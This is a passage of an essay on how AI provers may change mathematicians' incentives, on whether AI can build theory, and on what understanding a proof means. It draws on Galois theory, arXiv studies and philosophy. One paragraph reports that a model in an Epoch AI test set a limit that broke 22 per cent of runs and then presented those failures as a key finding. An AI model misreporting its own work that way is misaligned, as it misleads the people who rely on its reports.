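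Gowers supports the medallists on another point, that people learn from attempting a problem whether or not they solve it. When he was about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125. The gaps between them are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are both 6. He worked out that repeatedly taking the gaps between nth powers always leads to a constant, n! (the product of the whole numbers up to n). This didn't help him prove the theorem, but it helped him understand difference sequences much better when he met them in lessons years later. A machine that solves a problem first may remove the reason to attempt it.

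Lior Pachter, who taught in Berkeley's mathematics department for 18 years, accepts that the companies' goals conflict with understanding but says that the profession's goals do too. The medallists had written that mathematicians nurture students and ideas with great care. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) responds by listing people whom the profession failed, most of whom worked on the mathematics behind the Navier–Stokes problem. Universities denied Juliusz Schauder a post because of antisemitism, and he taught in a high school until the Germans murdered him. Employers told Karen Uhlenbeck, who later won the Abel Prize, that people did not hire women. Berkeley appointed Julia Robinson only after the National Academy of Sciences had elected her.

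Pachter's cases are strong evidence that mathematicians treated people badly, but weaker evidence about which kind of work earned credit. Olga Ladyzhenskaya, another of his examples, had proved that the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations always have a unique solution, and Robinson did much of the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem. Both had the kind of result that the system was meant to reward, but prejudice could still prevent such work from being rewarded.

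Doğan's criticism of how mathematicians get credit is more direct. Departments count papers and citations, and employers judge young researchers by their publication lists. He finds it strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to press for a different reward system.

After winning the Fields Medal, Gowers spent about half his working time for some five years editing the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts explain their fields to other mathematicians. He has said that medallists feel freer to take on such projects, and that he probably would not have been offered this one without the medal. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, says it is a shame that anyone should need a Fields Medal to feel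 justified in doing this work. He wants universities to give credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone might have thought of an idea, but he concedes that judging them will always be more subjective than checking a proof. It is therefore easier for a committee to stop rewarding solutions than to agree on what to reward instead.

### How committees could push either way

The choice matters because, in the toy model of divided time, a mathematician splits her time between problems and theory in the ratio p/t = (a/b)², where a and b are the rates at which committees reward problems and theory respectively. The years before AI are represented by a = 1 and b = 0.5, which means she spends 80 per cent of her time on problems.

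If committees conclude that a solution no longer reveals much about the person who submits it, and cut its credit to a quarter, then a = 0.25 and p/t = (0.25/0.5)² = 0.25. The share of her time she spends on problems falls to 20 per cent, and she produces twice as much theory as before. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind who wrote the other reply in Proofs and Prompts, would see nothing unusual in the fall in credit. People once put great effort into finding longitude at sea and offered large rewards for it, but anyone can now do it by satellite.

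The change is painful for a mid-career mathematician who built her reputation on solving problems. Even after she has rearranged her time, her total credit is half what it was, because committees still see only half the value of her theory.

Now suppose instead that committees keep counting solutions as they always have, and that AI makes each hour of solving nine times as productive. Credit in the model grows with the square root of the hours, so nine times the effective hours bring three times the credit, and a rises to 3. Then p/t = (3/0.5)² = 36, so she spends 97 per cent of her time on problems and her output of theory falls by 63 per cent. The same technology moves her in the opposite direction because the committees behave differently.

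This bears on Cowen's doubt about who decides the outcome. AI companies determine how productive an hour of solving becomes, but universities and prize juries determine a and b, which can have a larger effect in the model. A single department can do little, since its graduates will apply for jobs elsewhere. These figures all assume that AI doesn't help with theory. If it made both kinds of work nine times as productive, the split would return to 80 per cent on problems.

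### When everyone uses AI

The 97 per cent figure applies to someone who has AI while her rivals do not. Once everyone has it, people produce more solutions, but universities do not create proportionally more jobs. Suppose committees divide a fixed total of credit among all the solutions they see. If everyone produces three times as many, each solution earns a third as much credit. This exactly cancels the gain from AI, so a returns to 1 and people again spend 80 per cent of their time on problems. They solve three times as many problems as before and earn the same total credit.

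A mathematician who does not use AI is worse off. Each of her solutions also earns a third as much credit, but she produces no more of them, so her a is one third. She does best by spending 31 per cent of her time on problems and the rest on theory, but she still loses 46 per cent of her credit. In this version of the model, the same crowding leads people who use AI to stay on problems and the others to shift to theory.

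The credit for each solution could also fall faster than the number of solutions rises, for instance if committees lose interest in solved conjectures. If tripling the number of solutions cut the credit for each to a ninth, everyone would settle at about 52 per cent.

| Situation | Effective a | Time on problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 80% |
| Committees cut credit for a human's solution to a quarter | 0.25 | 20% |
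| One mathematician solves nine times as productively; credit for each solution is unchanged | 3 | 97% |
| Everyone uses AI and solutions share a fixed total of credit | 1 | 80% |
| As above, for a mathematician who does not use AI | 0.33 | 31% |
| Everyone uses AI; tripling the solutions cuts the credit for each to a ninth | 0.52 | 52% |

When everyone has AI, mathematicians move towards solving problems if the total credit that committees give for solutions grows as solutions multiply, and towards building theory if that total shrinks. Secrecy and the race to be first would complicate this, as would mathematicians who care more about the work than the credit.

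### What mathematicians are doing now

Nobody seems yet to have sorted recent papers into problem solving and theory building, asked mathematicians how they divide their time between the two, or counted the titles that announce the proof of a conjecture. Two studies of arXiv come closest, but neither is conclusive.

Contaldi finds that between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of papers grew 2.9-fold in differential geometry, about 2.4-fold in number theory, 2.3-fold in combinatorics and 2-fold in algebraic geometry. It grew 1.6-fold in numerical analysis and optimisation, the most computational subjects. Combinatorics, which traditionally attracts problem-solvers, grew only slightly faster than algebraic geometry, the subject of Grothendieck's theories. Every subject contains both problem-solving and theory-building, so a change in the mix of subjects would be weak evidence of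 a shift between the two anyway.

About two-thirds of the growth in mathematics papers came from more authors, and the rest mostly from people writing more. Single-author papers rose by 70 per cent, perhaps because people now ask AI for help they used to get from a collaborator, though the counts cannot confirm this. The break in the trend came in March 2026, well before the Navier–Stokes result, so the surge began before most mathematicians had reason to think that solutions were losing value. It looks more like the effect of better tools under the old rewards, the situation in which the model gives 97 per cent. But the counts measure papers rather than solved problems, and some of the new papers may not be good mathematics or solve much. When arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month from 1 October, it complained of thin and machine-written papers. The limit will make later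 counts hard to compare with earlier ones.

In the other study, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) used a language model to search all 32,944 mathematics papers that appeared on arXiv between 1 March and 20 August for authors' statements about how they had used AI. They classed 1,712 papers as using it for substantive mathematical work. Such papers rose from 1.4 per cent of the total in March to 14.1 per cent in August. Authors reported help with constructing proofs in 1,225 papers and with formulating problems in 146, a ratio of more than eight to one. The monthly ratio varied between about six and ten with no clear trend.

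Mathematicians were therefore using AI far more for proofs than for deciding what to prove. This could happen because AI pulls people toward solving problems, or because they hand over their proofs to have more time for theory. A count of what AI did can't distinguish the two, because it doesn't include how mathematicians used the time they saved.

AI use also varies across subjects. Combinatorics had 397 papers with substantive AI use, or 12 per cent of its total, while category theory, one of the most abstract subjects, had eight, or 4 per cent. But the rate was only 2 per cent in partial differential equations, where mathematicians have many precise problems to solve, so a subject's focus on problems or theory doesn't fully explain the variation. Differences in how willing people are to disclose AI use could explain some of it.

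Jin and colleagues also found 717 records of open problems in the papers with substantive use, 510 of them reported as fully resolved. The study did not check any proofs, and its definition of a named problem covers far more than questions that every specialist knows, since 36 of the problems dated from 2026 itself. The list of the oldest resolved problems begins with the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, so the language model probably misclassified some machine-checked versions of old theorems as new solutions.

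Both studies also end too early to show how mathematicians respond to a change in credit. Contaldi's counts stop in September 2026 and the other study's in August, before OpenAI's October release and before universities had judged many candidates in light of it. People wrote almost all of the counted papers expecting the old rewards.

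## What theory building consists of, and how far AI does it

Theory building can be a refuge from AI only if machines are poor at it. It involves noticing that separate facts have a common cause, choosing which objects to study, finding definitions that capture them, and then proving the basic lemmas. A machine could be good at some of these steps and bad at others. A good theory makes old results easier to prove and raises questions that nobody could have stated before.

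### Abel and Galois

The quadratic formula needs only arithmetic and a square root. By the mid-sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians had longer formulas for equations of degree three and four, which also use cube roots. Mathematicians call such a formula a solution in radicals. For more than 250 years nobody found one for the quintic, the equation of degree five, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula works for every quintic.

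Abel's proof settled the question but gave no way to tell which equations can be solved in radicals. For example, x⁵ = 2 has a solution in radicals, but x⁵ − 4x + 2 = 0 does not. Évariste Galois found a way to tell before he died in 1832, aged 20.

In 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange had asked why the old formulas worked, and noticed the role of swapping roots. If r and s are the roots of x² + bx + c = 0, then r + s = −b and (r − s)² = b² − 4c. Swapping the roots changes the sign of r − s but not its square, and any expression that no swap changes can be calculated from the coefficients. Taking a square root then gives r − s, which together with r + s gives r and s. Lagrange found similar expressions behind the cubic and quartic formulas. For the quintic, his method led to an equation of degree six, which was worse than the one he started with.

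Galois took the rearrangements of the roots as his objects and kept only those that preserve every equation with rational coefficients that the roots satisfy. For example, x⁴ − 5x² + 6 = 0 has the roots √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. Exchanging √2 and −√2 preserves all such equations, but exchanging √2 and √3 turns the true equation (√2)² = 2 into the false one (√3)² = 2. Only four of the 24 rearrangements preserve them all. Galois called the collection he kept the group of the equation.

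He then needed a definition that corresponded to taking a root, and a lemma connected the two. Suppose p is a prime and the pth roots of 1 are already available. Taking a pth root of a known number either leaves the group unchanged or shrinks it to a group 1/p the size. The smaller group must also be normal, meaning that it stays the same as a whole when any member of the larger group relabels the roots. An equation therefore has a solution in radicals exactly when steps of this kind can shrink its group until only the rearrangement that moves nothing is left.

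| Equation | Size of the group at each step | Solution in radicals |
|---|---|---|
| General quadratic | 2, 1 | Yes |
| General cubic | 6, 3, 1 | Yes |
| General quartic | 24, 12, 4, 2, 1 | Yes |
| x⁵ = 2 | 20, 10, 5, 1 | Yes |
| General quintic, and x⁵ − 4x + 2 = 0 | 120, 60, then stuck | No |

For the quintic, the process stops at 60 rearrangements. These fall into families of 1, 12, 12, 15 and 20, whose members turn into one another when the roots are relabelled by one of the 60. A normal subgroup must consist of whole families, including the family of one, and its size must divide 60. Adding up families gives totals such as 13, 16, 21 and 25, but the only totals that divide 60 are 1 and 60. The only possible next step is therefore from 60 to 1, which is not allowed because 60 is not prime.

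Abel's theorem is now the last row of a table whose other rows explain the formulas that people had found by ingenuity. The theory also explains why a regular 17-sided polygon can be drawn with a ruler and compass, as Gauss showed in 1796. The relevant group has 16 members and can be halved four times. Each halving corresponds to taking a square root, which can be done with a ruler and compass.

Galois's definition, from around 1830, also made it possible to ask which groups belong to some equation with rational coefficients. This is the inverse Galois problem, which is still open in general. In September 2026, Chiou's *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem* reported that amateurs and mathematicians had found all 25,000 cases of one version. In that race, people used AI tools to work on questions that exist only because of Galois's definition.

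Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that the ideas in a proof matter more than the result. Klainerman says that Abel's original proof is essentially forgotten, while Galois's framework became fundamental throughout mathematics. This is a little unfair to Abel, who had begun to study which equations can be solved before he died at 26. The word "abelian", for groups in which the order of two operations doesn't matter, comes from that work.

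### Noticing patterns and guessing formulas

Machines have helped mathematicians notice connections for several years. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind worked on knots with two Oxford mathematicians, András Juhász and Marc Lackenby. They trained a neural network on geometric measurements of the space around a knot to predict the knot's signature, a whole number that comes from algebra. The predictions were far better than chance, which suggested a connection nobody had suspected. They then measured how much the network relied on each input and found that three mattered most.

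Juhász and Lackenby combined those three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that it is close to twice the signature. They found counterexamples to this conjecture and proved a corrected version. The network provided a hint about where to look, while people supplied the definition, the conjecture and the proof.

Something similar happened with elliptic curves. A straight line through two rational points on such a curve, or a tangent at one of them, generally meets the curve again at another rational point. On y² = x³ − 2, for instance, the tangent at (3, 5) leads to (129/100, 383/1000), and repeating the process produces infinitely many points. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to produce all the rational points this way, leaving aside a finite set. This curve has rank 1.

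Yang-Hui He and his colleagues trained programs to predict an elliptic curve's rank from the counts at primes that match the coefficients of a modular form. When they averaged those counts over thousands of curves of equal rank, the averages rose and fell in waves as the primes grew. They named the waves murmurations, after the patterns of flocking starlings. Mathematicians were still working to explain the pattern in full in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight*.

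Some programs go further and write down conjectures themselves. The Ramanujan Machine, which a team at the Technion in Israel published in 2021, searches for formulas such as

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − ...)))

It can do this without supervision because a wrong guess soon disagrees with the known digits of e. A formula that agrees to a hundred digits is probably true, and a mathematician can then try to prove it. No calculation could confirm in this way that the kind of question Klainerman prefers is a good one. He would like to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations behave well for all starting motions outside some small exceptional set. He prefers this question for physical reasons, since he thinks we would learn more about real fluids from the answer than from OpenAI's blow-up, which he expects to be highly unstable.

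### Lemmas and libraries

Of the steps in theory building, AI provers have come closest to mastering the proof of basic lemmas, as First Proof's October tests showed. Those tests gave the provers finished statements, but a theory builder also has to decide which lemmas are basic.

This decision matters a great deal in a formal library such as Mathlib. Each definition there has to serve theorems that its author has not yet thought of, so designing a library is a form of theory building. Jeremy Avigad, who directs a US institute for computer-aided mathematics, describes in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) what happened when an AI company finished such a project early.

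In 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, and Maryna Viazovska began to formalize her proof that the E8 lattice is the densest possible arrangement of spheres in eight dimensions. Volunteers joined, as did the company Math, Inc., which contributed and then stopped communicating. In early 2026 the company's agent, Gauss, completed the formal proof. Avigad considers that proof nearly worthless on its own, because nobody had doubted the theorem. The participants had wanted to understand the argument better and build a library for later work.

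Avigad says AI-generated formal proofs "tend to be verbose and narrowly focused on the task at hand". The project's leaders feared that an announcement of success would remove any reason to rewrite the code, as Bessis's remark on a slide had removed the reason to write up his theorem. The company agreed to credit them and help with the revision. Models have improved since Avigad's description in March, but a system that only has to produce a proof the kernel accepts still gains nothing from making a lemma more general than the proof requires.

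### Choosing which idea to pursue

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, set the problem of finding an elliptic curve of rank at least 30. The record had stood at 28 for eighteen years until Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* explains that such curves seem hard to construct, so Epoch AI hoped an AI solution would come from "a useful new idea". A solver only has to supply the curve and 30 independent points, which a program can check.

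On 20 August 2026 a curve of rank at least 30 appeared on the public leaderboard, credited to Claude with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell. Rank 31 followed three days later. The search had taken mathematicians years, as Bischoff pointed out in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, and Claude beat the record in days. In October a mathematician posting on Mastodon as theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had regained the lead with rank 32.

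The searches relied on a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006. The headline in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), a weekly column on mathematics and AI, was that the race "shows AI's current limits". The result is better evidence of skilful searching than of the new idea that Epoch AI had hoped for. It also does little to answer the deeper question of whether ranks have any limit. Each new record shows that any limit must be at least that high, but no list of records can prove that there is none.

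Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that needed judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

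A month later none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task, though Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference would matter in theory building, where an author has to discard many plausible definitions before finding a good one.

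In another of the group's tests, agents had to invent a new technique for training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the gains from a recent human technique that the models had never seen, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. These early results involve a single human invention. All of these tests concern research on AI, so they bear on mathematics only if choosing good ideas is a similar skill in both fields.

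### Ding's comparison of 11 problems

*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026), by Yang Ding of the University of Edinburgh Business School, compares how AI and human texts present work on the same 11 mathematical problems. AI sources had reported a solution, a disproof or a substantial advance on each one. The problems include the Navier–Stokes equations with a force, the unit distance conjecture, quantum parallel repetition and two questions in commutative algebra. A textual screen reduced 440 candidate human papers to 58 that made a claim about the same problem as the AI text. Ding matched the AI account of each problem with up to five human papers of similar length, for 31 comparisons in total.

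Six statistical models then scored the texts. Five used words and pairs of words, and had been trained on other papers of known character. One, for example, had been trained to distinguish theorem papers from reviews, and another to distinguish papers about methods from announcements of results. The sixth was designed to find claims that connect different fields. Ding expressed each gap between the AI and human scores in standard deviations of the human papers on the same problem, then averaged over the 11 problems. Positive numbers in the table mean that the AI texts scored higher, and the brackets hold 95 per cent intervals.

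| What the text emphasises | All 11 problems | Full AI texts, 5 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving the problem | +1.01 (0.05 to 2.08) | +0.05 (−0.24 to 0.42) |
| Linking fields | +0.86 (0.17 to 1.46) | +0.58 (−0.41 to 1.55) |
| Explaining methods | −1.18 (−1.85 to −0.53) | −0.53 (−2.06 to 1.20) |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 (−1.27 to −0.19) | −0.32 (−1.44 to 0.97) |
| Follow-up questions | −1.09 (−1.90 to −0.39) | −0.11 (−0.78 to 0.72) |
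| Generality | −0.12 (−0.50 to 0.23) | −0.90 (−1.57 to −0.26) |

The middle column fits the idea that AI systems close problems and connect fields while people do more to make results useful to others. All six gaps keep the same direction when any one of the 11 problems is left out. But the main analysis used structured summaries of the AI work. When Ding used complete AI texts, which were available for five problems, the gaps on resolving the problem and on follow-up questions almost vanished. The directions stayed the same, but five of the six intervals included zero.

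The sample of human papers is also limited. Navier–Stokes and Euler account for 35 of the 58 papers, and five of the problems have only one paper each. The study does not explain how it measured spread for those five, although a standard deviation needs at least two papers. Ding says the scores describe how texts present research and do not measure thinking, correctness or the effect of using AI.

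The nature of the problems may explain some of the pattern. They were open until an AI system solved them, so most of the human papers must have proved weaker results. An author who has solved part of a problem naturally explains what the method cannot do and what remains to be done, while a company announcing a solution has less reason to. The company could probably raise several of the scores by asking its model to add a section on open questions, without making the model any better at theory. The study still suggests that AI accounts, as companies have published them, give readers less of what they need to build on a result.

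### Why a theory is hard to train on

Klainerman's main argument against AI theory building is about how models are trained. A model improves by reducing its loss function, a number that measures how badly it does a given task. He asks what the loss function would be for discovering algebra, calculus or quantum mechanics. He adds that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that produced a new concept.

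The point about finished texts is weaker than it looks, because published proofs also leave out the search that produced them, and AI provers have learned to search anyway. Developers could reward a correct answer, and the models found their own ways of reaching it. If definitions are different, it is because nobody has an equally good way to reward them.

Lean shows the difference. It accepts these lines without complaint:

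```lean
def IsCurious (n : Nat) : Prop := n = 17 ∨ n = 40

theorem forty_is_curious : IsCurious 40 := Or.inr rfl
```

The first line defines a number as curious if it is 17 or 40, and the second proves that 40 is curious. The definition is well formed and the theorem is true, but neither is useful. The kernel would treat Galois's definitions the same way, since it checks only that a definition is well formed.

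A system could be rewarded for definitions that make proofs shorter, but the benefit arrives late. Suppose, for illustration, that a new theory takes 300 lines to set up and then cuts each later proof from 50 lines to 20. After one theorem, the total is 270 lines longer than it would have been without the theory. The totals are equal after ten theorems, and after a hundred the theory has saved 2,700 lines. A system rewarded after one theorem would learn to avoid building the theory.

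Human judges have had the same difficulty. In 1831 Siméon Denis Poisson, refereeing for the Paris Academy of Sciences, found Galois's memoir too unclear to assess, and it was not published until 1846, 14 years after Galois died. Someone who wanted only Abel's theorem had little reason to work through Galois's longer argument. Asking experts to rate new definitions would be quicker than waiting to see what theorems they lead to, but a model trained on those ratings would learn to produce definitions that experts rate highly, whether or not the definitions are useful. Tao has the same worry about every measure of this kind.

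Theory might come as a by-product of proving harder theorems, as Bessis says it did for people. If machines also need new concepts to prove hard theorems, training them on ever harder problems will lead them to invent some. But machines can handle much longer and uglier arguments than people can, so they may need concepts less. The successes so far mostly suggest that machines can prove a lot without new concepts. The unit distance and Navier–Stokes proofs both relied on ideas that specialists already had.

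### Forecasts

In an essay of August 2026, Bruce Schneier and a co-author argue that current AI systems are strong at searching and recombining ideas but weak at building sustained new theory. Their example of pure search is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial formulas can undo other polynomial formulas. The counterexample was hard to find but quick to check. They expect AI to become capable of new theory, probably "sooner rather than later". The essay predates the Navier–Stokes result and the finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and people will have to study those proofs to find out whether either contains a new framework.

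Litt took a similar view a few weeks later. According to the summary of the interview *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), today's models can combine known techniques and search enormous spaces but still struggle with intuition, theory building and identifying the right questions. Both assessments describe particular models at a particular time, not what is possible in principle.

Jacob Tsimerman expects the remaining gap to close soon. *ICM 2026* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026) reports that he ended his Fields Medal lecture in July by suggesting that AI would become superhuman at mathematics in the next few years, and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. He had just announced that he was temporarily leaving mathematics to work for Google DeepMind, which gives him a stake in the forecast, although he may have taken the job because he believes it. Klainerman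 calls the prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralises young mathematicians, but its effect on morale has no bearing on whether it is true.

Klainerman objects, more convincingly, that Tsimerman treats mathematics as a closed system, a set of established fields with lists of problems. Physics and other sciences have repeatedly supplied questions from outside, and somebody has to notice that these need new mathematics. That work could keep people involved for a long time, but it would not exclude AI, because AI systems also work on physics.

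Barak writes in Windows on Theory that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories is "bound to be disappointed". He expects people to remain important for other reasons, including education and the value of curiosity in itself. He adds that humans have always used abstraction to cope with complexity, and he expects AI to use it to make its own findings understandable. Avigad wrote in March that AI was also moving toward deep insights and far-reaching generalisations.

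Tao's forecast at the same congress concerns a later stage, when work enters the canon, the accepted theory that mathematicians teach to the next generation. He said that mathematicians hope for this above all, and that it is the part least amenable to optimisation by AI. The people who teach would have to accept even an excellent machine-made definition, which would slow its spread but would not show that a person had to invent it.

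Klainerman himself looks forward to handing proofs over to AI. His group's proof of the stability of black holes is well over two thousand pages long, and he can think of no goal more important than finding a shorter, more conceptual one. If AI could carry his ideas through to complete proofs, he would concentrate on finding unifying concepts, the work he enjoys most. This is the move toward theory that the second of the two opposite claims predicts, though as an established professor he is free to follow his taste.

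### Evidence that would settle it

The most convincing evidence that AI can build theory would be a definition that an AI system introduced and that mathematicians outside the company that built it then used for their own purposes. Mathematicians put Galois's theory to several new uses, but this took decades. Counting how often other people reuse AI-made definitions would be a useful start, if the count excluded the company's own papers and papers that use a definition only to explain the original proof.

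Mathematicians could get a quicker answer by testing a model on frameworks that appeared after its training data ended. They would give the model only the facts and problems known beforehand and ask it to organise them. Referees who did not know which theory was the model's could then compare it with the human one. This is close to Epoch AI's design, and it would need many cases, because a model might produce a theory that is different from the human one and just as good.

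A formal library would allow a stricter test. An AI system would reorganise one area of Mathlib, and other people would then prove a fixed set of theorems that the system had never seen, some using the old library and some the new. If the people using the new library found shorter proofs, and found them faster, the new definitions would be useful. Developers would be tempted to train models on such a test, though, and the models might then learn to write definitions that suit the theorems people usually choose for it. The result would also depend on which theorems were chosen, since Galois's theory would have scored badly if they had all been about particular quintics.

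## What it means to understand a proof

In their complaint about AI companies, the Fields Medallists assume that having a proof is different from understanding it. A small theorem shows the difference. The first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4².

One proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² uses induction, which means showing that a statement holds for 1, and that whenever it holds for some number it also holds for the next. The first odd number is 1, and 1 = 1². If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². So the statement holds for every n.

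The other proof is a picture:

```text
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The 1 is a square of side one. The three 2s form an L-shape around it, making a square of side two. Five 3s extend that to side three, and seven 4s to side four. Each new L has one entry for every row of the old square, one for every column and one for the corner, so it has two more entries than the L before it.

Both proofs are valid, and they are more similar than they look, because adding an L is the induction step in visual form. But induction can only confirm a formula someone has already guessed. The step from one total to the next works equally well for the false formula n² + 1, and only the check at n = 1 rules that out. Someone who looks at the picture can find the formula there, and other theorems too. For example, starting with one small cube and repeatedly wrapping a layer around three faces adds 7, then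 19, then 37 cubes of the same size, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 4³.

Most mathematicians would say that the picture shows why the theorem is true. Philosophers disagree about what it means to show why, and Boston Review suggests that the definition a person prefers may determine whether they think machines can understand mathematics.

### Seeing why a result holds

In 1978 the philosopher Mark Steiner distinguished proofs that explain a theorem from proofs that only establish it. He proposed that an explanatory proof makes clear how the result depends on a property that distinguishes an object in the theorem from similar objects. Readers should be able to replace that object, keep the idea of the proof, and see how the theorem changes. The picture of the odd numbers passes this test, since replacing the square with a cube leads to a new theorem.

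Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives a richer example. Multiply two numbers that are each a sum of two squares, such as 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and the product is also a sum of two squares. Anyone can check this by multiplying out the brackets in

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

but the formula seems to come from nowhere. The other proof uses the Gaussian integers. Multiplying a + bi by its mirror image a − bi gives a² + b², which mathematicians call the norm. Because i and −i behave identically in arithmetic, the mirror image of a product is the product of the mirror images, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. A product of two sums of squares is therefore the norm of some Gaussian integer, which makes it a sum of two squares.

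This proof also fits Steiner's description, because replacing i with the square root of −2 gives the same theorem for numbers of the form a² + 2b².

The main objection, which Michael Resnik and David Kushner made in 1987, is that a proof explains a result only to somebody, and only in answer to a particular question. The Gaussian integers explain nothing to a reader who doesn't know what i is, and a reader who wants to find the two squares for a particular product can do so faster with the formula. Resnik and Kushner added that logicians find Leon Henkin's proof of the completeness of first-order logic highly illuminating, although it is hard to say which characteristic property it depends on.

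### Being able to do things with a proof

Avigad notes that mathematicians also praise proofs for being simple, general or deep, and thinks a theory of understanding should cover these virtues. He identifies understanding with abilities. A teacher asked what it means for a student to understand groups will probably list what the student can do, such as giving the definition, finding examples, telling different kinds of group apart and applying the theorems. Someone who understands a proof can summarise it, pick out its key step, justify each inference and find similar proofs.

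In *Understanding in mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2024) offer a narrower account that they consider complementary to Avigad's. They say that understanding a proof means reconstructing its plan. The reader has to work out how the author broke the main goal into smaller ones and be able to reproduce the reasoning behind each choice.

Their main example is James McKay's 1959 proof of Augustin-Louis Cauchy's theorem about groups. In McKay's version, if a group has n members and a prime p divides n, then the number of members x with xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. Here 1 is the member that leaves every member unchanged when multiplied by it.

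McKay considers every list of p members whose product is 1. There are n^(p−1) of these lists, because the first p − 1 entries can be anything and they determine the last. Moving the first entry to the end gives a list whose product is also 1. Repeating the move produces p different lists, unless all the entries are the same, in which case that entry solves xᵖ = 1. So n^(p−1) is the number of solutions plus a multiple of p. Since p divides n, it also divides the number of solutions. For the six rearrangements of three objects and p = 3, there are 36 lists. Three have equal entries, and the other 33 form 11 sets of three.

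A reader can check all of this and still wonder why anyone would think of making such lists. McKay explains the idea in his introduction with the case p = 2. In the group's multiplication table, every row contains 1 exactly once. If ab = 1 then ba = 1, so the 1s off the diagonal come in pairs. When the number of rows is even, so is the number of 1s on the diagonal, and those mark the solutions of x² = 1. A reader who knows that the lists generalise these pairs, and that moving an entry to the end generalises swapping a and b, could have found the proof.

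One objection to defining understanding by abilities is that people can appear to have abilities they lack. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, recalls a chess trick in which a novice plays two grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves onto the other board. The novice is guaranteed one win or two draws, but nobody would credit the novice with a grandmaster's skill. Similarly, a person who passes on a chatbot's answers can summarise a proof and respond to questions about it without understanding it.

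An examiner can expose that person by taking the chatbot away. The chatbot is harder to test because it might be repeating explanations from its training data. Avigad replies to this kind of worry that a theory should describe abilities in enough detail to explain a performance. Adding long numbers, for instance, depends on adding single digits and keeping track of their places. Someone who lacks either ability will fail on new cases, so the objection is mostly a reason to design better tests.

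### What a community knows

William Thurston wrote his 1994 essay in reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had warned against speculative mathematics. One of their examples was Thurston's geometrization conjecture, which describes the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces and includes the Poincaré conjecture as a special case. They complained that he had never fully published his proof of a large part of this conjecture. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget that Thurston was defending his own work.

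In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston asks how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he found that specialists relied on many unwritten facts and knew that some published theorems were false. Their knowledge was in their minds and conversations, and documents played a supporting role. One specialist could often explain a proof to another in minutes, though the same proof would take an hour to present in a talk and 15 or 20 pages to write up.

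Thurston had seen a field decline when understanding of it did not spread. Early in his career he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". He believed that plenty of good questions remained, but his papers were very hard to read without his background, and newcomers saw little credit left to win. By the time of the essay, he thought, few mathematicians understood the subject as well as people had at its height.

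This illustrates the harm that the medallists fear from fast solutions more clearly than the finite simple groups do, and a human mathematician caused it. When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he mailed his course notes to about 1,200 people, and seminars around the world worked through them. His proof was still difficult to explain. Some parts took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, and for other parts it was the reverse.

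Jaffe and Quinn (1994), in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, answered that Thurston had steered the discussion away from reliability and the written record. Their objection is serious because a community can be confident and wrong. Experts quickly accepted Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Thurston's own example, on the strength of its main ideas. They were right about the ideas, but the proof had a gap. The written record also matters because a written proof outlasts the people who understand it.

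### Proofs that nobody reads in full

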